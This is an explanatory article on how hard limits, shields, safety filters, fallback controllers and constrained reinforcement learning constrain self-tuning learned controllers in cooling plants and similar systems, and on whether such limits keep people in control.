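# Hard limits around learned, self-tuning controllers: do they keep people in control?

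## How a learned controller and its limits work

Some industrial and medical systems now run under learned controllers, programs whose behaviour comes from data rather than from an engineer's rules. Some of these controllers are also self-tuning: they retrain or readjust themselves on new operating data without a person approving each change. The people responsible for such a system usually set limits on what the controller may do. The envelope is the full set of those limits, together with what happens when the controller reaches one. Whether an envelope leaves people in control depends on where each limit sits and who can change it. A plant that makes cold water for a building can illustrate most of the possibilities.

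### A chiller plant and its rules

Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant. The plant in this example cools one large building with three chillers, two pumps and a cooling tower. The pumps push cold water through coils, and fans blow warm air from the rooms across them. The air loses heat and moisture, and the water comes back warmer. A chiller, a large refrigerating machine, moves that heat into a second loop of water, which carries it to the cooling tower outside, where evaporation releases it. The example is a simplified version of the two plants in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), which describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane put a learned controller in charge of chillers at a university and at a mixed-use commercial site.

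Each machine already has its own small controller. APPA's *Building Control Systems*, a reference text for facilities managers, describes the common pattern, called feedback, as a sensor, a controller and a controlled device. Inside a chiller, a sensor measures the temperature of the water leaving the machine. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the setpoint, and makes the compressor work harder or more gently, then the sensor measures again. With a setpoint of 42°F (about 5.6°C), the loop holds the water near 42°F as long as the machine has capacity, but it does not check whether 42°F is a sensible target.

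In most plants, the loops get their setpoints from the sequence of operations, a rule-based program that engineers write from experience and physics. The program also determines how many machines run. *Chilled water plant optimization strategies*, a trade article in Consulting-Specifying Engineer, gives a typical rule for two pumps that each cover half of the design flow: the second starts once the flow rises above 47% of the design flow. An operator can look up this rule to see why the second pump is running.

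Rules of this sort handle trade-offs less well. A chiller uses less energy when it makes slightly warmer water, because its efficiency depends mainly on the temperature gap between the cold water it produces and the warm water it rejects heat into. But slightly warmer chilled water carries away less heat per litre, so the pumps have to move more of it. The best balance shifts with the weather, the number of people in the building and the state of the equipment. Luo and colleagues argue that there are too many combinations of setpoints for engineers to write rules that come close to the best one in all conditions.

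### A controller that learns

Reinforcement learning finds such a balance from experience. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard description, in which a program takes an action, receives a reward and an observation of the new situation, and over many rounds learns a policy that earns as much reward as possible. In the chiller plant, the state is the current set of sensor readings. Luo and colleagues used 50, refreshed every five minutes. The action is a set of commands, such as a setpoint for each chiller and the number of pumps to run. The reward is the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes, so using less electricity earns more reward. The policy maps readings to commands. It does the job of the sequence of operations, but is learned rather than written by a person. The small feedback loops remain and follow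 the setpoints they receive.

The policy in the Trane trials chose commands by searching. Ten neural networks trained on the plant's records predicted, for any state and proposed set of commands, the average power the plant would draw over the next 15 minutes. At each step the program generated up to 100,000 candidate sets of commands, discarded those that broke a limit, and normally sent the one with the lowest predicted energy use. It penalized candidates on which the ten networks disagreed, since disagreement is a sign that the records contain little about such commands.

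Records of rule-based operation show the effects of only a narrow range of commands, because fixed rules issue many of the same commands day after day. The controller therefore has to explore, which means trying commands whose effects are uncertain. Using the best action known so far is called exploitation. Luo and colleagues set the exploration rate at 5%, or about fourteen decisions in a full day of five-minute steps. The program chose these trial commands only from candidates already found to be within the limits, and it gave higher scores to those with more uncertain effects.

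The controller needs limits because its reward covers only energy. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) includes a deliberately trivial exercise in which a program sets how many of three chillers run. The best policy is to run none when there is no constraint, and one when the program must run one or two.

Self-tuning adds a complication. A plant changes as scale and dirt build up in its heat exchangers and its sensors drift, and it changes again, abruptly, when someone cleans the one or recalibrates the other. Luo and colleagues therefore retrained their networks every day on all the data collected so far. They did keep a check on new models: a test score, built from a few dozen relationships that cooling experts expected to see, was the main deciding factor in whether to deploy one. Ali, Rehman and colleagues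 (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, automate more of the cycle for a controller that positions the chilled-water valves in hotels. At two o'clock each night a small computer in the building makes up to 10,000 updates to the controller and scores the new version on Sundays that it kept out of the training data. Promotion then swaps the new version in between two decisions. The team has so far run the controller only in shadow mode, which logs its commands and never executes them. (Their comparison table lists the Trane controller as frozen at deployment, with periodic updates, but daily retraining puts it among the self-tuning ones.)

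With either schedule, the controller running today is not the one engineers tested last month, so approval of one version is weak evidence about the next. The limits are the part that is supposed to stay fixed.

### Where a limit can sit

A limit can be placed on the controller's commands, on predicted sensor readings, in a separate checking component, or in the rule for handing the plant back to a simpler controller.

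Limits on commands, called action constraints, are the easiest to enforce because the program can check each command before sending it. Luo and colleagues give the example of a chiller setpoint that must not exceed 42°F. If the proposed setpoint is 43°F, the program doesn't send it.

The building, however, depends on the temperature of the water that actually arrives. An observation constraint limits what the sensors will later read. In the same trials, for example, the highest reading from a temperature sensor over the coming minutes must not exceed 45°F. No one can check that when the command goes out, so the networks predict the highest reading for each candidate command, and the program adds the spread of the ten predictions to their average as a margin. If the average is 44.6°F and the spread is 0.2°F, the total is 44.8°F and the candidate passes. If the spread is 0.6°F, the total is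 45.2°F and the program discards the candidate. The 45°F limit is as fixed as the 42°F limit, but the networks that predict the reading are retrained daily, so the same command in the same weather can pass on Monday and fail on Thursday.

A separate component can check each command before it reaches the machinery. In the Trane trials, the building management system, the software that already ran the equipment, had its own safety checks and could alter a command before passing it on. Ali and colleagues let a valve move at most ten percentage points from its last executed position in any five-minute step. If the valve is 40% open and the controller commands 75%, the valve goes to 50%. Training cannot loosen this check, because it has no adjustable parameters. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a study of learned heating and cooling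 control in occupied homes, includes a simpler check, a fixed layer that forbids thermostat setpoints below 17°C. More elaborate checkers include shields and safety filters. A shield uses a formal safety rule and a model of the plant to block or replace unsafe actions. A safety filter changes a proposed action as little as it can while keeping the plant in safe states.

The rule for handing over control matters when the other limits fail or leave the learned controller with no permitted action. A simpler controller, called the fallback, then takes over. In the chiller plant, the fallback is the old sequence of operations. Luo and colleagues made this sequence the default, so the plant ignored the learned controller's recommendations until an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the sequence automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount,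 or if it produced no command because of a software fault or contradictory limits. Either company could also withdraw the learned controller by hand, and a person at Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a similar way to hand back control in Google's own data-centre cooling.

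Other handover rules give people a smaller role. Ali and colleagues designed one that lets a unit move from shadow to active control either on an operator's order or automatically, after at least five hours with a predicted violation rate below 40%. A separate register must also list the unit as live before any command reaches a valve. The unit returns to shadow mode automatically when its measured violation rate reaches 60%. An active unit with a measured rate of 50% would stay under learned control, so the 60% threshold, which a person chose, affects the rooms as much as any temperature limit does.

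### Hard and soft limits

A hard constraint is a limit that no action may break, whatever the gain. The 17°C floor is one, so the controller may not choose a setpoint of 16°C to save energy. A soft constraint is a limit that the controller may break by incurring a penalty or within a set allowance. The comfort target in *From Data to Valves* is soft. The reward carries no comfort penalty while the temperature is within 0.5°C of its target, and the penalty reaches its maximum at 2°C from the target. The controller may leave a room 2°C too warm if the energy saved outweighs the penalty. Because the penalty stops growing at that point, it is the same for a room that is 5°C too warm.

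An action constraint can be strictly enforced, but an observation constraint generally cannot, because the weather and the people in the building also affect the reading. Luo and colleagues could tolerate small violations of their sensor limits, but they found it very hard to decide how heavily to penalize them and could not guarantee that there would be none. As a compromise, their filter keeps the reading within the 45°F limit whenever the prediction is right.

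Engineers also use the word "hard" more loosely. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a case study from an Australian university, the hard constraints are terms in the reward. The controller receives a large negative reward until it meets each constraint in a set order, and only then can it earn a positive one. The policy learns a strong order of priorities this way, but breaking a constraint still only lowers its reward. Penalties of this kind give no theoretical guarantee of safety at every decision, according to the review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026).

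### Who decides what

| Who | Before operation | While the plant runs |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope designer: whoever decides the limits, such as engineers, facility managers or regulators | Picks the numbers, the sensors they apply to and the handover rule | Can tighten or relax a limit |
| Operator: the person who supervises the running plant | Can advise on the limits | Switches the learned controller on, and off again |
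| Vendor: the company that supplies the controller or the control software | Chooses the reward, the exploration rate and the retraining schedule | Monitors performance, repairs faults and may withdraw the controller |
| Affected users: the people in the rooms | Usually decide nothing; the comfort limits stand in for them | Can complain, or turn a thermostat where they have one |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. In the cooling trials, Trane supplied the control software, helped write the limits and controlled the switch.

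Nobody in the table picks the next setpoint, and with a fully self-tuning controller, nobody approves changes to how the program picks it either. People still choose the limits, and the question is whether that counts as control. Few would deny that someone who sets a thermostat controls the temperature, even though they don't operate the boiler. But a thermostat behaves the same way every day and has a single setting that anyone can read. Within its limits, a learned controller can find commands that no one anticipated, and those limits may consist of dozens of inequalities.

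People who build and study these systems give four answers to whether hard limits keep people in control. Some say they do if a separate component enforces them, because nothing the controller learns can then alter them. Others say engineers should train the controller itself to respect the limits, chiefly through constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises reward while keeping a separate penalty below a set threshold. People in plant operation rely on several layers of limits and a person who can return the plant to its rules at any time. Sceptics say limits only move the judgement into the choice of numbers, sensors and handover thresholds, where it is harder to see.

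## The view that limits enforced outside the learner keep people in control

The best argument for putting the limits in a component outside the learner is that the component doesn't have to change when the learner is retrained. If engineers can prove that the component blocks every unsafe command, whatever the learner outputs, the proof also covers every later version of the learner, including a bad one. People keep control in the sense that they wrote the rule that limits every version.

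Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) made this separation argument in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They attach a shield to the learner and assume little about the learner beyond the form of its inputs and outputs, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how it works inside or how fast it improves. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) defines the learning problem so that every policy in the training sequence must satisfy the safety rule, while only the last must earn the highest reward. In a chiller plant that retrains daily, each day's controller is one of those policies and must satisfy the rule.

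The Trane trials used the same networks to predict energy use and to check whether a command would keep the water cold enough, so their sensor limits were not separate from the learner. A shield has its own model of the plant, which engineers can keep unchanged while the learner changes.

### Building a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the construction with a hot-water tank. A learned controller opens and closes the inlet valve. The heater's energy use depends on how full the tank is, but nobody knows exactly how, so the learner has to find out which levels use little energy. The safety rule, which doesn't depend on energy use, is that the 100-litre tank must never overflow or run dry, and that the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds, to limit wear.

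The engineers first write the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, in which G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". G(level < 100) rules out overflow. The formula G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) covers one half of the valve rule: if the valve is open in one second and closed in the next, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. Both are safety rules in the technical sense, because any breach happens at a definite moment and nothing that follows can undo it. A program then translates the formulas into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks the history needed to check the rule, such as how long ago the valve moved.

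The next step is to model the plant, using only the facts that bear on the rule. Here, those are an inflow of 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open and an outflow of 0 to 1 litre a second at all times. The model omits the heater. It may include behaviour that the real tank never shows, but it must cover everything the real tank can do.

The program combines the automaton and the model into a game with 602 states. One player, the controller, chooses the valve position, and the other, the environment, chooses any flow the model permits. Könighofer and colleagues describe how to solve such a game by working backwards. The program marks the states that break the rule, then marks every state in which, whatever the controller does, some permitted flow leads to a marked state. It repeats the second step until it finds no new states to mark. The unmarked states form the winning region, the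 states from which the controller can keep the rule forever.

Opening the valve commits the plant to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, 2 litres a second flow in and nothing flows out, so the tank gains 6 litres. A tank at 93 litres would reach 99, which is still below 100, but a tank at 94 would reach 100 and break the rule. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Closing the valve commits the plant to three seconds without inflow, while up to 1 litre a second drains away. A tank at 4 litres would fall to 1 at worst, but a tank at 3 could run dry, so the shield forbids closing the valve below 4 litres.

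The engineers specified 100, zero and three seconds, and the program calculated 93 and 4 from them. The designer also has no discretion over the result. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) notes that a safety rule that some controller can satisfy has exactly one most permissive controller. Two teams that start from the same rule and the same model will therefore permit the same commands.

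In operation, the shield permits a command only if it leads to a state in the winning region whatever the environment does. The proof that this works is by induction and does not depend on the learner's policy. Suppose the plant starts in the winning region. From any state there, at least one command keeps the plant in the region, and the shield permits only such commands. The plant is therefore still in the region at the next step and, by the same reasoning, at every later step.

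Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks a command only if, in the model, some course of events after that command would break the rule no matter what the controller did later. A looser shield would be unsafe in a plant that fits the model. But if the plant departs from the model, the run counts as a win for the controller in the game, and the guarantee no longer holds. For example, a supply that delivered 3 litres a second would overflow the tank from 93 litres even if the shield had no errors.

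Synthesis can also show that a set of limits is impossible to satisfy. Suppose the tank held only 7 litres. Opening the valve could add 6, so opening it would be safe only at a level of zero, which the rule already forbids. The program would find no winning strategy, and the engineers would know about the conflict before anyone switched the plant on. Könighofer and colleagues say the practical answer in such cases is to lower the safety requirements, if possible. People can make that decision in advance. In the Trane trials, such a conflict could come to light while the plant was running.

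### Before the choice or after it

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses a command. A pre-shield gives the learner a list of the commands that are safe in the current state, and the learner picks one. A post-shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces the command only if it is unsafe. With the tank at 95 litres and the valve closed, a pre-shield would offer only "stay closed". If the learner chose "open", a post-shield would send "stay closed" instead.

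A pre-shield lets the learner choose among the safe commands, which is useful when there are many and only the learner can identify the cheapest. The learning algorithm must accept a list of forbidden commands, and Könighofer and colleagues note that several popular algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with any controller, even one that has stopped learning, and the controller needs no information about the shield. That suits a building whose vendor supplies a finished controller that nobody on site can inspect or modify.

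Post-shields complicate learning, though. Suppose the learner proposes "open", the shield sends "stay closed", and the plant then uses little energy. If the learner credits "open" with the good result, it learns something false about the plant. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend tying the reward to the command the shield sent. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways of scoring the blocked proposal: the learner can penalize it or give it the same reward as the replacement. With either method, the finished policy may still contain unsafe commands, so the shield has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues also suggest that the learner submit a ranked list, from which the shield sends the highest-ranked safe command. The Trane program already scored its candidate commands, so it could easily have supplied such a list.

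Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, ran their trained policies with and without the shield. At the end of training, the policies had no violations with the shield but were still unsafe without it. Months of operation without violations behind a post-shield therefore show only how the controller and shield perform together. An operator who trusted that record and bypassed the shield during maintenance would be running a controller whose behavior without the shield nobody had examined.

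### Shields that accept some risk

The tank's shield assumes the worst case at every step. This works when the worst case is an inflow of 2 litres a second, but sensors and actuators also fail occasionally. A model that ignores these failures is too optimistic, while one in which everything can fail at any moment may leave no safe command. Könighofer and colleagues describe probabilistic shields as a compromise. These block a command if, even with the most careful control afterwards, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps would exceed a threshold.

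Judging each command separately, however, lets small risks add up. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a four-step process in which the chance of failure must not exceed 10%. At each step, command A is safe and command B has a 10% chance of causing failure. The shield allows B at the first step because the controller could choose A from then on. If nothing has gone wrong, it allows B at each later step for the same reason. A learner that chose B all four times would fail with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%, without the shield ever intervening.

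Newer shields solve this by making past risks count in later decisions. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does so by adding safety information to the state itself. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), in *SC2*, use a similar device for more complicated rules. Their program stores a promised probability of staying safe along with the plant's state. After each command, it assigns a new promise to every possible next state. The average of these promises, weighted by how likely each state is, must be at least as high as the old promise. In the four-step example, the promise starts at 90%. If the learner chooses B, the failed branch has a 10% chance and a promise of 0%, so the surviving branch, which has a 90% chance, must have a promise of 100%. From then on, the program permits only A.

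The same accounts can handle nested rules. An engineer could require, for example, a 99% probability that the plant only ever visits states from which it has at least a 95% chance of never freezing a cooling coil. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shielded learner always keeps such rules, even during training, and can still find the best safe policy. Constrained reinforcement learning, by contrast, usually bounds an average cost, and its guarantees may hold only once training has converged. The proof for the shielded learner assumes the model's probabilities are right, but few facility managers could say how likely a coil is to freeze.

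Probabilistic shields have mostly run in toy environments. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that adds a shield to an ordinary training script, and demonstrates it on a simulated agent crossing a slippery floor beside lava. Averaged over five runs, agents with shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1% earned high reward early in training with only a few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. The user doesn't have to write or even inspect the model behind the shield. This will help more people use shields, but it weakens the claim that the person responsible for the plant has decided what the shield enforces.

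### Safety filters

Temperatures and pressures vary continuously, and control engineers have a method for them that needs no list of states. They choose a function h of the plant's state that is positive inside the limits, zero at the edge and negative outside. For water that must not exceed 45°F, h can be 45 minus the temperature. This function is a control barrier function if, from every state within the limits, some available command satisfies

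h(next state) ≥ λ × h(current state),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*, give this version for controllers that act in steps. The version for continuous time limits how fast h may fall, and the permitted speed shrinks to zero as the plant nears the edge. The guarantee is again an induction. If h is zero or more now, the condition keeps it at zero or more at the next step.

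At every step, the safety filter then solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the learner's proposal that meets the condition, and sends that command. When the command is a single number u, the filter minimises (u − proposed u)² subject to the condition on h.

Suppose the water is at 44°F, so h is 1. Over the next five minutes, heat from the building would warm it by 2°F, and the command u, which ranges from 0 to 3, cools it by u degrees, so the next temperature is 46 − u. With λ at 0.5, the next h must be at least 0.5, so the water can reach at most 44.5°F and u must be at least 1.5. If the learner proposes 1.0 to save energy, the filter sends 1.5 instead, but it would pass a proposal of 1.8 unchanged. If the filter sends 1.5, h is 0.5 at the next step and must not fall below 0.25, so with the same heating u must be at least 1.75. The water can approach the 45°F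 limit in ever smaller steps, but it doesn't cross it.

The learner's proposal of 1.0 would have brought the water to exactly 45°F, which is within the limit, but the filter changed it because of λ. With λ at 0, the proposal would have passed, and with λ at 0.9, the filter would have required 1.9. Ambadkar and colleagues also add a margin for the model's largest possible error. If the model can be off by 0.2°F, the minimum in the example rises from 1.5 to 1.7.

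In the example, the command takes effect within one step, but many commands in a plant are slower. If a chiller takes ten minutes to start, starting it can't affect the next five-minute reading, so a condition on the next step alone doesn't help. The plant can drift into what Ambadkar and colleagues call a trap state, in which every reading is within its limit but a breach is inevitable. Their filter, RAMPS, imposes the condition over several future steps and widens the margin as prediction errors accumulate. At each step it searches for the longest horizon over which a safe sequence of commands exists and sends only the first command of that sequence. If there is no safe sequence, a backup policy takes over.

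Ambadkar and colleagues report up to 90% fewer safety violations than existing safe-learning methods, in simulated tasks with as many as 348 state variables, but some violations remain. The filter learns both its model and its error margin from data, and it refreshes the model as training goes on. Its safety guarantee is relative to that model. The separation argument is therefore weaker here than for the water tank. The learner's policy can change freely, but the checker also tunes itself, so somebody has to check after each refresh whether the error margin still covers the real errors.

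Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed a predictive safety filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*. At each step, the filter takes the learner's command and searches for a plan that begins with that command or the closest one possible, keeps every limit along the way, and ends in a region where the plant is known to be safe. It sends the plan's first command, then plans again at the next step. If it finds no new plan, it can follow the rest of the old one, which still leads to the safe region, so the safety guarantee holds from one step to the next.

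Model predictive control, a standard method in industry, plans ahead in the same way. Ambadkar and colleagues point out that it optimises performance over the whole plan and so replaces the learned policy, whereas a filter keeps the learner's command whenever that command is safe. Engineers still have to supply the safe region, and *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) treats this as the main limitation of this family of methods. In a chiller plant, the natural candidate for the safe region is steady running under the old sequence of operations.

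### Switching to the fallback in time

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, is older than shields for reinforcement learning. A complex controller runs the plant because it performs well, and a simple controller that engineers can verify is the fallback. A third program monitors the plant and switches to the simple controller before the plant reaches a state that the simple controller couldn't handle. Only the simple controller and the switching program have to be trustworthy.

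The switching program has to hand control to the fallback while the plant is in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the fallback can still keep the plant within its limits. Suppose the water must stay below 45°F, the cooling falls short, and the water warms by 0.5°F a minute. The fallback starts a standby chiller, which takes ten minutes to begin cooling. The water warms by 5°F in that time, so the fallback must take over at 40°F or below. If the switching program waited until 44°F, the water would reach 49°F before the standby chiller had any effect.

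If the program checks the water only every five minutes, the margin has to be even wider. After a reading just below 40°F, the learned controller would keep running for another five minutes, and the water would warm by another 2.5°F before anyone started the standby machine. The margin is the rate of warming multiplied by the sum of both delays, or 0.5 × (5 + 10) = 7.5°F.

The automatic handback in the Trane trials reacted to a breach that had already happened, so it wasn't a Simplex switch. Reacting late was reasonable for cooling offices and shops, where a few warm minutes do little harm, but it would be a poor choice for a limit that protects a machine.

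Goodall and Belardinelli describe a program that tests at every step whether the plant's state is recoverable. It predicts what would happen if the learned controller's command were applied for one step and a simple backup controller then ran the plant for a fixed number of steps. The state counts as recoverable if the plant stays within its limits throughout and reaches a region in which the backup can hold it indefinitely. If the predicted chance of this is high enough, the program applies the learned command. Otherwise, the backup takes over. Bastani and Li divide control the same way in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*. The learned policy acts in the interior of the region that the backup can keep safe, and the backup takes over at the boundary. Engineers therefore need to verify only the backup, which may be as simple as a linear formula.

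Goodall and Belardinelli make the predictions with Gaussian processes, statistical models that give an uncertainty with each estimate. The program bounds the chance of failure over a whole run by adding up the chances it tolerates at each step. If it tolerates 1 in 100,000 per step, a run of 1,000 steps has at most a 1% chance of failure. A chiller controller that decides every five minutes takes about 105,000 steps a year, and over that many the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. For unlimited running, Goodall and Belardinelli propose a tolerance that shrinks over time, which keeps the total finite and makes the shield stricter the longer the plant runs.

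They tested the method on ten simulated control tasks and ran each five times. At the end of training, the shielded controller kept every limit in all ten tasks, although violations occurred early on, before the Gaussian process models were accurate. They compared the controller with two constrained reinforcement learning algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lag. The table shows four of the tasks, with the average reward first and the probability of staying safe in brackets.

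| Simulated task | Shield with backup | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a cart at a target speed without dropping the pole on it | 30.7 (1.000) | 152.0 (0.980) | 171.0 (0.811) |
| Drive a car up a hill without hitting a wall behind it | 91.3 (1.000) | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
| Reach a target past an obstacle | 22.9 (1.000) | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
| Make a one-legged robot hop forward without falling | 1,000 (1.000) | 1,005 (0.976) | 624 (0.000) |

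Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. Their method starts with a working backup controller and a region that the backup can keep safe, while the other two methods start with neither. It's fair to assume that a plant that has run on rules for twenty years has a backup controller. It is less likely to have a verified region, because nobody needed one to run the old rules.

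### The cost of caution

The hopping robot's perfect safety record came entirely from the backup controller. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned controller never moved the robot. The backup kept the robot upright for 1,000 steps and earned the full bonus for not falling, but the robot didn't learn to hop under its own control. Goodall and Belardinelli report this and attribute it to the backup controller and the small region in which they could verify it. The cart had a milder form of the same problem, with the shielded controller earning less than a fifth of PPO-Lag's reward.

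The chiller plant could have the same problem. If the fallback must take over once the supply water reaches 40°F and the plant normally supplies water at 42°F, the learned controller never runs. The plant would be safe, but the operators would be tempted to raise the limit or switch the check off to get some use from an expensive program.

Designers reply that the excess caution comes from the model or the fallback, and that engineers can improve both without touching the safety rule. A standby chiller that starts in four minutes needs a margin of only 2°F if the program watches the water continuously. The fallback could then hold off until 43°F, leaving the learned controller room to work around 42°F. Goodall and Belardinelli's own comparisons support this. They also tested an older shield whose backup heads for safety, and a newer version that looks for the most rewarding way back. On the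 obstacle task in the table, neither broke a limit, but the average reward rose from −1.82 with the older shield to 20.2 with the newer one. The results varied a lot between runs, and both shields had the advantage of an exact model and no noise.

A designer can also accept a little risk. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone to fly among buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that wind would push it off course. Their shields assessed risk over the next 20 steps, with risk thresholds of zero, 3% and 5%. With the zero threshold, the drone flew around a building and ended with a lower reward. With 3% or 5%, it flew between the buildings, and it kept a slightly safer distance, learned faster and got a higher reward than an unshielded drone. A cautious shield can also help learning. In another test, they modelled a second drone as if it were trying to cause a collision,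 and the shielded drone learned its route in a fraction of the time because it never had to learn to dodge.

Some recent shields adjust their own level of caution. In March 2026, Hilde Gerold and Sergio Lucia published a shield for chemical and process plants that becomes more or less cautious as uncertainty about the plant rises or falls. TU Dortmund's announcement, *New Publication in Computers & Chemical Engineering*, reports that the shield reduces unnecessary interventions and keeps its safety guarantees, but gives no figures. Lu et al. (2025), in *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, tested a related idea on a small wheeled robot. Their filter becomes stricter where its model fits the robot badly, and they report that the robot learned safely with little human intervention.

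In both designs, caution depends on how accurately the program models the plant, so the argument for separating the limits from the learner mostly holds. Könighofer and colleagues also describe shields that relax their threshold as the learner becomes more proficient, so the learner's performance determines how much risk it may take. A manager who approved a 1% threshold in January couldn't assume that it was still 1% in June, unless the designer had also set a ceiling that the shield could not raise.

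## The view that the learner should be trained to respect limits

Every shield and safety filter needs a model of the plant, and many plants have no model good enough. An engineer can model how fast a tank fills, but few could model how a conference room will respond over the next hour to warmer water in the coils, a sunny afternoon and forty people. The alternative is to train the controller to respect the limit, so that it learns from data which commands lead to breaches, just as it learns which commands save energy.

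Small breaches of many limits are also acceptable. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists planning, energy storage and load scheduling as tasks in which brief deviations are acceptable if the long-term average stays safe. Even some voltage and line-capacity limits can be exceeded temporarily, but a shield that assumes the worst case at every step would use energy to prevent this.

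A controller that has learned the limit can also plan around it. Suppose a chiller controller is trained without the 45°F limit, and a separate filter enforces it. On a hot afternoon, the controller lets the water warm until the filter overrides it, and the extra chiller starts at the hour when cooling costs most. A controller that predicts it will reach the limit at three o'clock can cool the building in the morning, when the outside air is cooler and the chillers run more efficiently.

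The simplest way to teach a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each breach, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody can check before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If it is too small, the controller learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the controller may learn nothing. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, ran into both problems with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle but had to stay inside a safe zone. With a penalty of 1, the robot earned reward but breached the limit very often, while with a penalty of 5 it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward.

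### A budget instead of a penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the penalty with a budget. Its standard form is the constrained Markov decision process, an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a second signal, the cost, alongside the reward. The learner looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r(π) is the expected total reward under the policy, J_c(π) is the expected total cost and d is the budget. In the chiller plant, the reward for each five-minute step could be minus the energy used, and the cost could be the number of minutes in that step when the water was above 45°F. With d set to one minute a day, the learner seeks the cheapest way of running the plant that overheats the water for no more than a minute a day on average.

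A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated power-system tasks, includes a data centre with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The reward covers energy use, money and carbon. Service failures, excess temperature and power shortfalls are three separate costs, so a designer can set a strict budget for one and a lenient budget for another.

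People choose the cost signal and the budget, both in units that a facility manager understands. "One minute a day" is easier to discuss than a penalty of so many kilowatt-hours per minute. Ray and colleagues add that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which further improvement doesn't make a system usefully safer, and the budget marks that point. They also expect limits to carry over between tasks better than rewards do. A rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building, and a water temperature limit applies whether the owner wants to save energy or money.

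The budget's units can mislead, however. The textbook version discounts future costs by a factor γ for each step. If γ is 0.99 and a step lasts five minutes, a minute of overheating 24 hours from now counts for about 6% as much as a minute now, so the budget is no longer in minutes per day. Ray and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by adding up the undiscounted cost over runs of fixed length.

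### Letting the algorithm set the price

The most common way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the budget back into a penalty but lets the algorithm find its size. It combines reward and cost in one expression,

L(π, μ) = J_r(π) − μ × (J_c(π) − d), with μ ≥ 0,

in which μ is the Lagrange multiplier, the price of one unit of cost. The learner adjusts the policy to make L as large as possible, while a second process adjusts μ to make it as small as possible. If the policy goes over budget, the second process can keep lowering L by raising the price, so the policy has to come back within budget. If the policy is well under budget, the price drifts down towards zero, and the learner goes back to saving energy.

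Training alternates between the two. The program runs the current policy, records reward and cost, and changes the policy to earn more of the reward minus μ times the cost. It then compares the average cost with the budget and updates the multiplier:

new μ = max(0, μ + η × (average cost − d)),

where η is a step size that the designer picks.

Suppose the chiller's multiplier starts at zero, the budget is one minute a day and η is 0.5. The first policy is trained with no penalty and overheats the water for 11 minutes a day. The multiplier rises to 0.5 × (11 − 1) = 5, so the learner's objective now penalizes each minute of overheating as much as 5 kWh of electricity use. The next policy runs the plant cooler and averages 5 minutes, which raises the multiplier to 7. The third averages 0.6 minutes, which is under budget, so the multiplier falls to 6.8. If the process settles, the average overheating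 equals the budget, and the final multiplier measures how strongly the limit restricts the energy savings.

*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a comparison of methods for controlling buildings, notes that the multiplier acts much like a fixed penalty weight, except that an algorithm adjusts it. The paper calls the version with a budget the "hard" formulation. Su and colleagues, however, class limits imposed by the Lagrangian method as soft, because the method cannot guarantee that a policy will respect them.

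Achiam and colleagues point out that only the policy at the end of training has any guarantee of meeting the budget. Earlier policies may exceed it, a weakness that matters for self-tuning controllers. In their tests, the four-legged robot kept roughly within its budget until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run. Running made unsafe behaviour much more rewarding, and the multiplier could not rise fast enough to offset this. Starting with a very high multiplier kept simpler robots safe but could substantially reduce their reward.

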